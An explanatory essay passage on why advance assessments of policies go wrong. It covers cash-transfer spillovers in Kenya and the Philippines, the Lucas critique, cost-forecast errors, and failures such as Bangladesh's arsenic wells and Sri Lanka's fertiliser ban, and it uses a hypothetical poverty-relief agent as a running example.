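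Under the federal rules, a small difference in an estimate could decide whether a fuel qualified. The 2007 law required ethanol from new plants to have emissions at least 20% below petrol's, including those from significant land-use change. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency calculated a 21% reduction for ethanol from a modern gas-fired plant, so the fuel passed by one percentage point. The law exempted older plants from the test. The European Union decided that its estimates were too uncertain to include in each fuel's score. In 2015 it capped the share of food-based biofuels that could count towards its transport targets, and it later began to phase out those with the highest risk, mainly palm oil. A US tax law of July 2025 required the Treasury to leave indirect land-use change out of its clean-fuel credit from 2026, which amounts to using an estimate of zero, lower than any in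 the table.

Later data have not settled the argument. The predicted 62% fall in US corn exports was measured against what exports would have been without the extra ethanol. Exports were about as large in 2016–17 as in 2007–08, but this does not refute the prediction, because they might otherwise have grown. Lark and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the expanded mandate. They found that the mandate had raised corn prices by 30% and added 2.1 million hectares of US cropland by 2016. The 2008 study had predicted a similar 2.2 million hectares for the country, but from more than twice as much extra ethanol. Lark and colleagues concluded that corn ethanol's emissions were no lower than petrol's and probably at least 24% higher.

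Taheripour and colleagues, who included scientists from Argonne National Laboratory, replied that the study overstated both how much land was converted because of the mandate and how much carbon that land lost. Part of the dispute is about how the land was used before, because recently cropped land has less carbon to lose than old grassland. Lark and colleagues defended their data and their conclusion. Researchers need a model to attribute a new field to the mandate, because satellites can show only that the field is new.

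### When people respond to the policy itself

Searchinger and colleagues assumed that the new fields would replace forest and grassland in the same proportions as farmers had cleared them in the 1990s. That pattern did not last in the Brazilian Amazon, where clearing fell by about 80% between 2004 and 2012 even though crop prices rose. Brazil had begun to enforce its forest laws more strictly, and large traders had agreed not to buy soybeans from newly cleared rainforest.

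The economist Robert Lucas gave a more general warning in a 1976 paper, "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique". Economists at the time often fitted equations to past data and used them to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that the equations describe how people behaved under the old policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect, so the fitted relations may fail when a government relies on them. This objection is now called the Lucas critique. In a well-known example, higher inflation used to go with lower unemployment. A government that tries to exploit this pattern leads workers and firms to expect inflation, and once they build it into wages, unemployment no longer falls.

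The poverty agent could make the same mistake with the village calculation. Suppose it has data only from one-off drought payments, when families spent 30 cents of each dollar on food and saved the rest for emergencies. From this it predicts that monthly payments will raise food demand by 10% and, at the end of the bad road, prices by 10%. But families who trust the payments to continue have less need to save, and might spend 60 cents of each dollar on food. Demand would then rise by 20%, and so would prices. Traders may also respond differently, because five years of payments could justify buying a truck to serve the village, while a single month's would not. If the supply elasticity rose to 9.5 as a result, prices would rise by only 2%. The agent's prediction of 10% could be wrong in either direction, even if it had fitted the old data perfectly.

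Lucas's critique led economists to build models from things that a policy is less likely to change, such as what people want and what firms can produce. CGE models partly address the critique because their households and firms choose again when prices change, but modellers still have to assume what people expect. UNCTAD describes two common types of model that follow an economy over time. In one, people do not look ahead at all, and in the other they foresee the future perfectly. Families in the agent's region would be somewhere in between, and their expectations would depend on whether promises made under earlier programmes had been kept.

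Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that the critique had undermined the equations economists actually used. Many policy changes are small, or people barely notice them. But a regular income for a quarter of a region's households would be a large and noticeable change, so the agent would have good reason to worry about the critique. It could measure the response directly with a field experiment, but a three-month pilot would only show how people behave when they expect the money to stop after three months.

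## What have field experiments found about people outside a programme?

A field experiment needs fewer assumptions than a model because it measures what real households and traders do. Most are randomised trials, in which researchers choose by lottery who gets a programme and later compare those people with the rest, who serve as the baseline. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference should come from the programme.

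That baseline is wrong if the programme also affects the comparison group. Suppose the foundation runs such a trial of the agent's payments. Families in both groups lose the $2 a month to higher maize prices, so the difference between them is still $30. This overstates the recipients' real gain of $28 and misses the other families' loss. If the payments instead raised everybody's wages by $5, the measured difference would still be $30, although recipients gained $35 and outsiders gained $5.

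Researchers can detect such spillovers by varying the share of people treated in each area. They might pay families in a third of the villages in some districts and in two-thirds of the villages in others, again by lottery. If people who receive nothing do better or worse in the districts where more of their neighbours are paid, the difference is a spillover.

### A thousand dollars each in western Kenya

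Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used this design in Siaya County, a poor and densely populated rural area of Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 of the area's roughly 65,000 households, using thatched roofs as its test for poverty. The total of about $10.5 million is close to the poverty agent's yearly budget. Families received the money by phone in three payments over eight months and knew that no more would follow. At the programme's peak, the payments equalled more than 15% of a year's output in the villages that received them.

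Egger and colleagues sorted 653 villages into 68 groups. In 33 groups, chosen by lottery, two-thirds of the villages received cash, while in the other 35 one-third did. Within each chosen village, the money went to every eligible household, about a third of all households. The average household lives within two kilometres of seven other villages, so they also calculated, for each village, how much cash had reached the villages around it.

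Most of the household surveys took place a year or more after the programme reached a village. The table shows changes in yearly amounts per household, in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. Each recipient household got $1,871 in those dollars.

| | Simple comparison of treated and untreated villages | Full effect on recipients | Full effect on non-recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | +$294 | +$339 | +$335 |
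| Income, without the transfers | +$79 | +$136 | +$225 |
| Wages | +$42 | +$74 | +$183 |

Non-recipients were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, about the same increase as recipients. The estimate is imprecise, but its range of roughly $90 to $580 excludes zero. The extra money came mostly from higher wages, because recipients spent their money at local businesses, which then paid out more to workers. Non-recipients had not run down their savings, and recipients had given them very little. Families too well off to qualify received most of the non-recipients' gains, so inequality within the villages did not fall.

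An ordinary trial would have given a badly wrong estimate of the effect on those businesses. Their revenue rose by 65% in villages that received cash and by 48% in those that did not, but a simple comparison of the two groups gave an estimated effect of minus $30 per household, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Surveyors also recorded the prices of 70 products every month in 61 markets. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by about 0.4% in the month when the most cash arrived near a market. The price of maize rose by 10% in the invented village at the end of a bad road, so the same formula implies that supply in Siaya was far more elastic. Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity, or *slack*, though they call this speculative. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and most had a single worker. A miller who spends half the day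 waiting for customers can grind more grain without buying a second mill or raising the price.

### How the multiplier was estimated

Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given away raised the area's output by about $2.50 over 29 months. This is the local multiplier:

multiplier = total change in the area's real output / total cash transferred

A short calculation shows how it can exceed 1. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar, and about 76 cents of that paid for work done in the area rather than for goods from elsewhere. Those 76 cents became other people's income. If these people also spend 76% of it locally, and so on, the total is

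0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

This assumes that everyone spends as recipients do and that businesses can always produce more, so Egger and colleagues also measured the change in output directly, in two ways. The first adds up spending and gives 2.58. Everyday purchases contributed 1.20, durable goods and housing 0.84, business investment 0.48 and inventories 0.07 (these sum to 2.59 because of rounding). The second adds up incomes, mainly profits and wages, and gives 2.47. The two totals should agree because one person's spending on local output is someone else's income. Their average is 2.52.

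The standard error of that average is 1.39, so a rough 95% range runs from −0.3 to 5.3. If the true multiplier were 1, an estimate this high would occur by chance about 14% of the time. A test that uses both measures together lowers this to 7%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that non-recipients gained, but much weaker evidence about how much total output grew.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the timing of the surveys. Household interviews began about nine months after the programme reached a village, so they missed much of the early spending. Leaving the first nine months out of the calculation lowers the two estimates to 2.07 and 1.44. Filling the gap with data from an earlier GiveDirectly trial nearby raises the spending estimate to 3.14. Egger and colleagues had said in advance that they would estimate a multiplier, but had not fully specified how. One of them, Paul Niehaus,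 co-founded GiveDirectly.

Several of the same economists later built a model of the area's economy and simulated the experiment in it. In *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the multiplier is 1.5 and prices rise by 1.3%, compared with 0.1% in the original results. The original experiment compared markets that had more cash nearby with markets that had less, so it could not detect a price rise common to all of them. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem. In the model, a simple comparison of treated and untreated villages understates the programme's effect on incomes by about 40%, and even designs that track nearby cash may miss 20%. Fewer than 1% of the villages end up poorer. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the team registered the model's structure and the predictions to be tested before estimating it.

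### Fewer infant deaths

*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 100,000 births, collected when a team returned to the same villages in 2023. In recipient households, deaths before the first birthday fell by 48% during the years of the payments, from 40 to about 20 per thousand births. Cash that went to neighbouring villages seems to account for part of the fall. Ineligible households saw no overall change, though there is some evidence of fewer deaths among the poorest.

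Deaths fell by about 40 per thousand when payments arrived around the month of birth, but hardly at all when the money came before the pregnancy. The difference between treated and untreated villages disappeared once the programme ended. Recipients gave birth in hospital more often, and women worked about 24 hours a week less in late pregnancy and the first three months after the birth.

A survey of income or spending does not count that rest as a gain. Deaths fell most in households whose consumption was predicted to rise only a little. An agent that learned to send money where it raised measured consumption most could therefore direct it away from the families in which it saved the most lives.

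### Eggs and stunting in the Philippines

Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, studied Pantawid, a Philippine government programme that makes regular payments to poor families who meet certain conditions. According to the World Bank, it started in 2009 and grew to reach 4.4 million households. The researchers found that stunting, which means being too short for one's age, rose by 11 percentage points, or 34%, among young children whose families did not qualify. The increase persisted two and a half years after the programme began.

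Filmer and colleagues attribute the harm to the price of perishable food. Eggs, which break and spoil, became more expensive, but rice and sugar, which traders can store or bring from far away, did not. *Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025), a review of twelve studies, puts the rise in egg prices at 6.0% in communities where more than 65% of households were eligible and 1.7% across all the communities, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Eeshani Kandpal, who worked on the original research, writes in the Center for Global Development's *When Does Cash Affect Prices?* that egg prices rose by up to 25%, which may refer to the worst-affected villages.

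The randomised design makes it likely that the programme caused the extra stunting, but the role of egg prices is less certain. A 6% rise seems small for so much harm. Other perishable foods may have contributed, since they also became more expensive across the country as the programme expanded. The affected families had little room to adjust, because the cut-off for the programme was only about $2.15 per person a day.

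### Job seekers in France and farm workers in India

People outside a programme can lose even if no price changes. Suppose 100 young people compete for 40 vacancies, and a programme coaches half of them. Of the 50 who are coached, 25 find work, compared with 15 of the other 50. Researchers running an ordinary trial would conclude that coaching raises the chance of a job from 30% to 50%. But without the programme, 20 people in each half would have found work, so the coaching moved five jobs from one half to the other without creating any.

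Researchers can detect a programme's effects on people outside it only if they also have places without the programme. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) included such places in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, a study of a French scheme that helped young, educated people look for work. In each of 235 local labour markets, a lottery set the share of job seekers offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A second lottery chose which job seekers received the offer.

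Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, job seekers assigned to the scheme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains soon faded, and they had come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who did not get help. This displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the scheme had very little net benefit.

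In India, by contrast, the benefits of a programme spread through the labour market. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the national scheme that guarantees rural households paid work on public projects. The state of Andhra Pradesh was introducing biometric payment cards to reduce theft and delays, and a lottery decided which of 157 sub-districts got them first. Sub-districts are large enough to contain most of a local labour market, so any effect of the cards on wages would occur mainly in the sub-districts that had them.

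The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme. Private employers raised wages, probably because workers with a reliable alternative could turn down low pay. Returns to land fell, so landowners bore part of the cost, much as the smallholder with two labourers would in the poverty agent's region. An evaluation that counted only the scheme's own payments would have missed the landowners' losses and most of the households' gains.

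### Why outsiders gain in one place and lose in another

The recipients in Kenya brought new money into local shops, and the shops could serve them. In France, the programme helped some people compete for jobs without giving employers a reason to create more. Outsiders are therefore more likely to gain when a programme adds demand that local people can meet. If the supply of jobs or eggs is fixed in the short term, others tend to lose when one person gains.

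The share of people treated affects how much demand a programme adds. Allen and Gentilini conclude that cash transfers have little effect on most prices but can raise them where many households receive the cash and sellers struggle to supply more. A programme's conditions can also concentrate demand on one service. When an Indonesian programme required mothers to give birth with a doctor or midwife, midwives raised their fees by 10%.

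Programme size does not fully explain why Kenya and the Philippines differed. An earlier version of the research by Filmer and colleagues put the shock at 15% of village income in a Philippine village with typical coverage, which is about as large as the shock in Kenya. Philippine prices rose in villages with higher coverage than that, so a larger shock may be part of the explanation. Kandpal also points out that Pantawid paid families every month for years, while GiveDirectly's money was a single windfall. Families who expect an income to continue may keep buying more eggs.

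Good market access can either limit price rises or make them larger. Good roads limit them, as in the village calculation, and the Siaya study area lies on Kenya's main national road. Egger and colleagues still found slightly larger price rises in its more isolated markets. They also cite an experiment in Mexico in which cash raised prices and food deliveries lowered them, with small effects except in remote villages. But remote markets also tend to have more spare capacity. In the model by Walker and colleagues, the same transfers cause more inflation and have a smaller multiplier in places with urban characteristics, where businesses are already busy. According to Allen and Gentilini, there is no longer a consensus on whether remote or well-connected markets are at greater risk.

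Whether extra demand raises prices may depend on how quickly supply of the product can grow. An idle miller can serve more customers immediately, but a village can't produce many more eggs until somebody has raised more hens. Price rises also don't explain every loss. Allen and Gentilini mention a large public-works programme in Malawi that left non-participants in the same communities with less secure access to food, although researchers detected no rise in prices.

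The poverty agent's plan resembles both cash programmes. It would pay a quarter of the region's households, a smaller share than in the Kenyan villages that received cash. But poor families often live near each other, and in some villages the share could exceed 65%. Because the payments are monthly and the region's roads are bad, the Philippine results might be a better guide to those villages than the Kenyan average. Filmer and colleagues suggest choosing whole areas instead of individual households in such cases. If everyone in the poorest villages receives money, no family there faces higher prices without also getting the payments. They estimate that the extra cost would be moderate.

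### Effects that these experiments miss

The missing intercept would also include any national effects. The Kenyan payments were less than 0.1% of the country's GDP, too little to change the exchange rate or interest rates, and the money came from donors outside the area. A national programme would need funding from taxes, borrowing, aid or newly printed money. Egger and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to such a programme, especially if a government printed the money.

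The same problem hides many political effects. The researchers in Kenya checked local public services in treated villages and found no change. But if a provincial government responded to the payments by moving its clinic budget elsewhere, villages with and without payments would both lose clinics, and comparing them would not reveal the loss.

Slow effects are also hard to measure. The estimate of the Kenyan multiplier covers 29 months, during which few households moved away and the payments did not affect how many did. Over a longer period, workers might move to where wages have risen, which would shrink the wage gain and spread it over a larger area. Groundwater could take even longer to run low, and by then the agent's pumps may have spread to the comparison villages, leaving researchers without a baseline.

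## How often have advance assessments been wrong, and why?

Grading an advance assessment requires a written prediction, a later measurement and a baseline. Agencies seldom pay for the measurement, partly because the result might embarrass them. Researchers have therefore used whatever cases left enough records, and how they found those cases affects what their averages mean.

### Regulations often cost less than expected

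Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared government cost estimates for 25 mostly American environmental and workplace-safety rules with later studies of what the rules had cost. They searched the literature, consulted more than 50 experts, and kept the rules that had both an estimate from an experienced agency and a fairly detailed later study. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error.

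| Agency's estimate of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The journal version by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) covers 28 rules and has a similar split for total cost, with 14 estimates too high and 3 too low.

Some of these rules cost less than expected because they achieved less than planned. After the US government limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Other rules cost less because people found better methods. Analysts of the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85% of the gas from power-station smoke, but they typically removed about 95%. In the most extreme case, officials expected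 a limit on a toxic chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three.

Benefits can also fall short of advance estimates. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators had overestimated benefits by 25% or more for 10 of 22 rules or requirements, and underestimated them for six.

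The figures in the 1999 comparison cover only direct costs, such as buying and running a filter, and leave out the effects of higher prices on other industries. Harrington and colleagues cite general equilibrium studies that put the long-run cost of US regulation to society 30 to 50% above the direct spending. An agency could therefore overestimate what firms will spend on filters and still underestimate what the rule costs the economy.

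### Public works cost more than expected

Forecasts for construction projects tend to err in the opposite direction. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) collected data on 2,062 public projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. They covered eight types of project and included every project for which they could find reliable data. The table gives the average errors in forecast costs and benefits for five of the types. "Benefits" usually means use in the first year, such as the number of train passengers. The last column combines the two averages to estimate how far the forecasts overstated the benefit from each dollar spent.

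| Type of project | Cost compared with forecast | Benefits compared with forecast | Overstatement of benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | +96% | −11% | 120% |
| Rail | +40% | −34% | 112% |
| Tunnels | +36% | −19% | 68% |
| Power plants | +36% | −6% | 45% |
| Roads | +24% | −4% | 29% |

On average, costs exceeded the forecast for all eight types and benefits fell short of it, and forecasts did not improve over the 86 years. Flyvbjerg and Bester say that conventional analysis overstates benefit-cost ratios by roughly 50 to 200%. That range seems too high for roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. (For dams, their text gives an average overrun of 85% where their table gives 96%.)

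They suspect the true record is worse, because owners of badly run projects are less likely to release data. But the sample also contains only projects that somebody chose to build, and that selection would produce overruns even if every forecast were honest. Suppose the poverty agent gets estimates for ten pump schemes, each of which would actually cost $1 million. Each estimate can be wrong by up to 20% in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about $836,000, so an agent that picks the scheme with the lowest estimate will typically spend almost 20% more than it expected. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows.

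Some forecasts are dishonest. Harrington and colleagues cite Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Moses routinely underestimated costs to win approval, then asked for more money once the work was half done and legislators were too embarrassed to refuse. Harrington and colleagues also suggest why regulators overestimate costs instead. Firms complain loudly if a regulator underestimates what they will have to pay, whereas a public agency and its building contractor both want the project to grow. The direction of the error seems to depend on who gains from it. An agent that has to persuade a foundation to fund its pumps has much the same incentive as Moses to underestimate costs.

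The data do not quite support Flyvbjerg and Bester's claim that cost-benefit analysis is "worse than worthless" because it misinforms people who think it is informing them. A forecast can be badly wrong about a project that is still worth building. If a railway's planners expected $3 of benefits for every dollar of cost and made the average errors for rail, the railway would still return about $1.41 per dollar. The data also leave out maintenance costs, and benefits that grew after the first year.

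### Environmental predictions that nobody could check

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to check 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the documents. Of the 488 predictions they could check, 79% were accurate or nearly accurate. They could not check the other 377, so they confirmed only 44% of all the predictions.

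This audit gives an easy prediction, such as that a car park will not harm a distant wood, the same weight as a difficult one. Ralf Buckley used a stricter test in a 1991 audit of Australian projects, comparing predicted quantities with measured ones, and put average accuracy at 44%. Accuracy was lower where the damage was worse than predicted. Few other researchers have made this comparison. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), mentions only a handful of studies.

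### Predicting the next trial from the last one

An assessor who cannot measure a programme's effects in advance can look up what similar programmes did elsewhere. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) tested how well this works, using evaluations of development programmes from deworming to microfinance. AidGrade, an organisation Vivalt had founded to gather these evaluations, searched for published and unpublished studies of 20 types of programme and accepted any that tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

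*Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, summarises the published results, which draw on 635 papers. In the median case, an assessor who used one study to predict whether a similar study would find a gain or a loss would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions of the size of the effect would typically be wrong by about 249%. For example, if similar programmes had raised incomes by $10 a month, a prediction of $10 for the next one would typically miss by about $25.

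Some effects are much more consistent than others. In a 2019 presentation of the research, Vivalt reported a slightly higher median of 67% and listed three effects whose direction could be predicted correctly at least 90% of the time: bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial training, predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. Chance differences between samples accounted for only 9% of the variation in results, so most of the differences between places were probably real.

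Not everyone accepts this way of measuring the problem. According to the forum thread *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, the economist Rachel Glennerster considers the problem much less serious than Vivalt does. In a 2017 article, Glennerster and Mary Ann Bates argued that assessors should ask whether the reasons a programme worked also hold in the new place, instead of averaging past results. In the thread, Vivalt denies that differing averages mean "everything is terrible" and prefers not to sum up the problem in one number.

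Published margins of error do not cover differences between places. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, sorted similar trials into small groups, mostly of three, and predicted the result of one trial in each group from the others. If the effect were the same in each trial, the predicted ranges should have contained the result 80% of the time. For trials of "nudges", small changes to things like letters and reminders meant to influence behaviour, the ranges contained it only 38% or 42% of the time, depending on the grouping. For microcredit the figure was 73%, but with 15 groups the shortfall could easily be chance. The range for the Kenyan cash multiplier, already wide, likewise covers only the uncertainty about Siaya, not how the multiplier might differ elsewhere.

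Published trials can also overstate how well interventions work. The same chapter on trial design cites DellaVigna and Linos, who compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two US government teams. On average, the nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, while the government teams' nudges raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals favouring trials with large effects.

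Experts forecast trial results better in some settings than in others. In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how 15 different incentives would affect the effort that online workers put into a typing task. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the forecasters. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate. But the task took only ten minutes and involved no market prices or officials. Katherine Casey and colleagues collected forecasts for a village development programme in Sierra Leone, which they revisited 11 years after it began. Local policymakers, who knew the country best, were too optimistic about the programme. DellaVigna and Vivalt have since set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects researchers' forecasts before the results are known (Hear This Idea podcast,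 2021).

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. One reason may be that a government cannot always run the same programme. In 2009 Kenya announced a plan to hire extra primary-school teachers on fixed-term contracts, for much less than civil servants earned. Trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores, perhaps because they had to do well to keep their jobs.

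*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) examined the pilot, which ran from June 2010 to October 2011 in 192 government schools. A lottery gave 64 schools a contract teacher managed by World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. Another 64 got a teacher on the same kind of contract, managed by the Ministry of Education, and the remaining 64 got no contract teacher.

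Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools they rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. This contrast depends on adjusting both figures for the schools' earlier scores. Without that adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. Bold and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign that their method produced the contrast, but the evidence for it is weaker than the adjusted figures alone suggest.

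Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. A better explanation is the response of the national teachers' union to the plan. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and after a strike in 2011 the government agreed to make them permanent. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about losing a temporary one. The union's campaign did not formally cover teachers in the pilot, but surveys suggest it changed what those working for the ministry expected. Teachers in the ministry's schools also waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays improved less. Bold and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative.

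They had also tested different versions of the contract. Pupils gained most, about 0.4 standard deviations, when teachers got the higher of two salaries and the school's management committee was trained to supervise them. Only a few schools tried each combination, so the figure is uncertain. The national scheme did not use that version.

The union had no reason to fight a charity over 64 teachers, so a small charity-run trial could not have revealed the union's opposition. The poverty agent could face the same problem if a pilot went well and the province then took over the payments.

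### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

In the 1970s, many families in rural Bangladesh drank from ponds and rivers that carried cholera and other diseases. UNICEF and the government promoted tube wells, which are narrow pipes with hand pumps that bring up germ-free water. The wells were cheap, and families drilled millions more at their own expense.

The standard tests of well water at the time did not include arsenic, which occurs naturally in the region's sediments. In 1983, doctors in neighbouring West Bengal traced skin disease to arsenic in wells. In 1992, British geologists reported on the chemistry of about 150 Bangladeshi wells. They had tested for many elements but did not test for arsenic. Officials in Bangladesh did not find arsenic in the country's wells until 1993. A villager later sued the geologists' employer, but Britain's highest court ruled in 2006 that the employer had owed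 the villager no duty of care.

A national survey at the end of the 1990s found that 27% of shallow wells exceeded Bangladesh's arsenic limit, which is five times the World Health Organization's guideline value. About 35 million people were drinking water above the limit. In 2000 the epidemiologist Allan Smith and colleagues called this the largest mass poisoning of a population in history. Skin damage typically takes about ten years to appear and cancers take longer, so a trial that followed families for two or three years would have shown less diarrhoea and no sign of harm.

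The planners had a sound model of waterborne disease but did not consider arsenic, and a more accurate cholera forecast would not have led them to consider it.

The remedy had side effects too. Testing teams painted contaminated wells red and urged families to use other sources. In 2011 Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam compared families whose wells happened to contain arsenic with families in the same villages whose wells did not. Child mortality had been similar in the two groups before the campaign, but afterwards it was 27% higher among families with contaminated wells, probably because many had gone back to water with more germs.

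### The Sardar Sarovar dam

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river and the dam's canals. It did so without a proper plan for resettling the people the project would displace, although its rules already required one. Thayer Scudder, an anthropologist who advised the Bank, had reported in 1983 that the resettlement planning was inadequate.

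After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. The review's 1992 report estimated that the reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people and that the canals would affect the land or livelihoods of about 140,000 farming families. Environmental studies that should have come before construction were still unfinished. When India failed to meet the Bank's conditions, the Bank had relaxed them or postponed the deadlines. Morse and his colleagues advised the Bank to "step back" from the project.

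An internal report by Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice-president, explained some of this in the same year. Staff advanced their careers by getting loans approved, and many saw project appraisals as a way to sell a loan to the board. More than a third of the projects completed in 1991 were unsatisfactory by the Bank's own standards. In terms of an impact penalty, the Bank measured the harm but reduced its weight, λ, whenever the penalty threatened the loan.

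The board voted to continue with stricter conditions, but India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993 and finished the dam with its own money in 2017. The Bank created its Inspection Panel in response to the dispute. The dam's supporters point out that its canals now supply water to millions of people in dry parts of Gujarat. That may justify the dam, but it does not excuse the missing plan, because the families in the reservoir area still lost their land.

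### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In spring 2021 the government abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. It cited public health, but the ban also saved foreign currency, which the country was running out of.

Agricultural scientists warned publicly that harvests would fall steeply and that the country could not make enough compost in time. In a survey that July by Verité Research, a think tank in Colombo, 85% of farmers expected smaller harvests, though about two-thirds supported organic farming in principle. The government then turned away a shipment of organic fertiliser from China after tests found harmful bacteria in it.

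The government lifted the ban in November, too late for much of the main rice season. That season's harvest fell from about 3.1 million tonnes to 1.9 million, and the government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation.

The ban was only one cause of this loss. Fertiliser prices were rising worldwide, and a country short of dollars would have imported less even without the ban. Nobody can say precisely how much the ban contributed, because it covered the whole country, leaving no districts for comparison. A trial in one district would have shown the damage within a single season, while farmers elsewhere grew enough rice to make up for it. By skipping the trial, the government gave up the value of learning before committing (quasi-option value), which the original ten-year plan would have preserved.

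### Scott's simplified schemes and Hirschman's hiding hand

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a pattern in failures like Sri Lanka's. He argues that a government has to simplify a society to manage it from the centre, so it maps fields, fixes surnames and counts harvests. Problems begin when planners rebuild the society to match this simplified picture. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because timber was the only product they counted. The first crop grew well on the soil that the old forest had built up, but later ones grew poorly. In the 1970s, Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, where their knowledge of their old fields was no longer much use. Scott calls such practical local knowledge *metis*.

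According to Scott, the worst disasters need four conditions: a simplified view of society, great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He advises planners to take small steps, prefer reversible ones, and expect both surprises and inventiveness from the people affected.

Scott chose the cases in *Seeing Like a State* because they had failed, so the book cannot show how often large schemes fail. He also acknowledges that simplification can save lives, as when health agencies track diseases through standard reports from hospitals. His argument about imposed simplification doesn't fit every failure either. Bangladesh's planners did simplify by treating germ-free water as safe, but nobody forced families to drill wells.

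Three decades earlier, the economist Albert Hirschman had drawn a more cheerful lesson from planners' ignorance. "The Principle of the Hiding Hand" (1967) describes a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that depended on bamboo from nearby forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once in several decades. The managers brought in bamboo from villages across the region, and researchers began to look for faster-growing plants, so the mill ended up with a more varied supply. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might never have built the mill. Hirschman argues that people underestimate their own creativity. Underestimating the difficulties by about as much therefore helps them, because they take on projects they turn out to be able to finish.

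If that were typical, projects that cost more than expected should also tend to bring greater benefits than expected. Some do, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which Flyvbjerg and Bester mention cost 45% more than forecast and produced 90% more benefits. But in about 80% of their projects, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. They also tested whether a few great successes might outweigh the many disappointments, as they can for an investor in start-ups, and found that the disappointments outweighed the successes.

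The test covers only construction projects, and a count of first-year passengers would miss the kind of benefit Hirschman had in mind, such as what the mill's managers learned about supply. The data are still good evidence against relying on creativity to rescue a poor forecast. Hirschman's story also depends on the people who had the problem being able to solve it. The mill's managers had money and staff to look for new bamboo, but a landless family facing a higher maize price because of the poverty agent's payments has neither. The agent may also never learn that the family needs help.

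### Four kinds of failure

Most of these failures are of four kinds, though one project can suffer from several.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not looked for | Nobody asked about the effect | Arsenic in Bangladesh |
| Wrongly modelled | Analysts considered the effect but misjudged its size or direction | Forecasts of rail passengers and of trade after NAFTA |
| Known but overridden | Somebody gave a warning and the decision-maker went ahead | Sardar Sarovar, Sri Lanka |
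| Changed by people's response | People changed their behaviour because of the policy, as in the Lucas critique | Contract teachers in Kenya |

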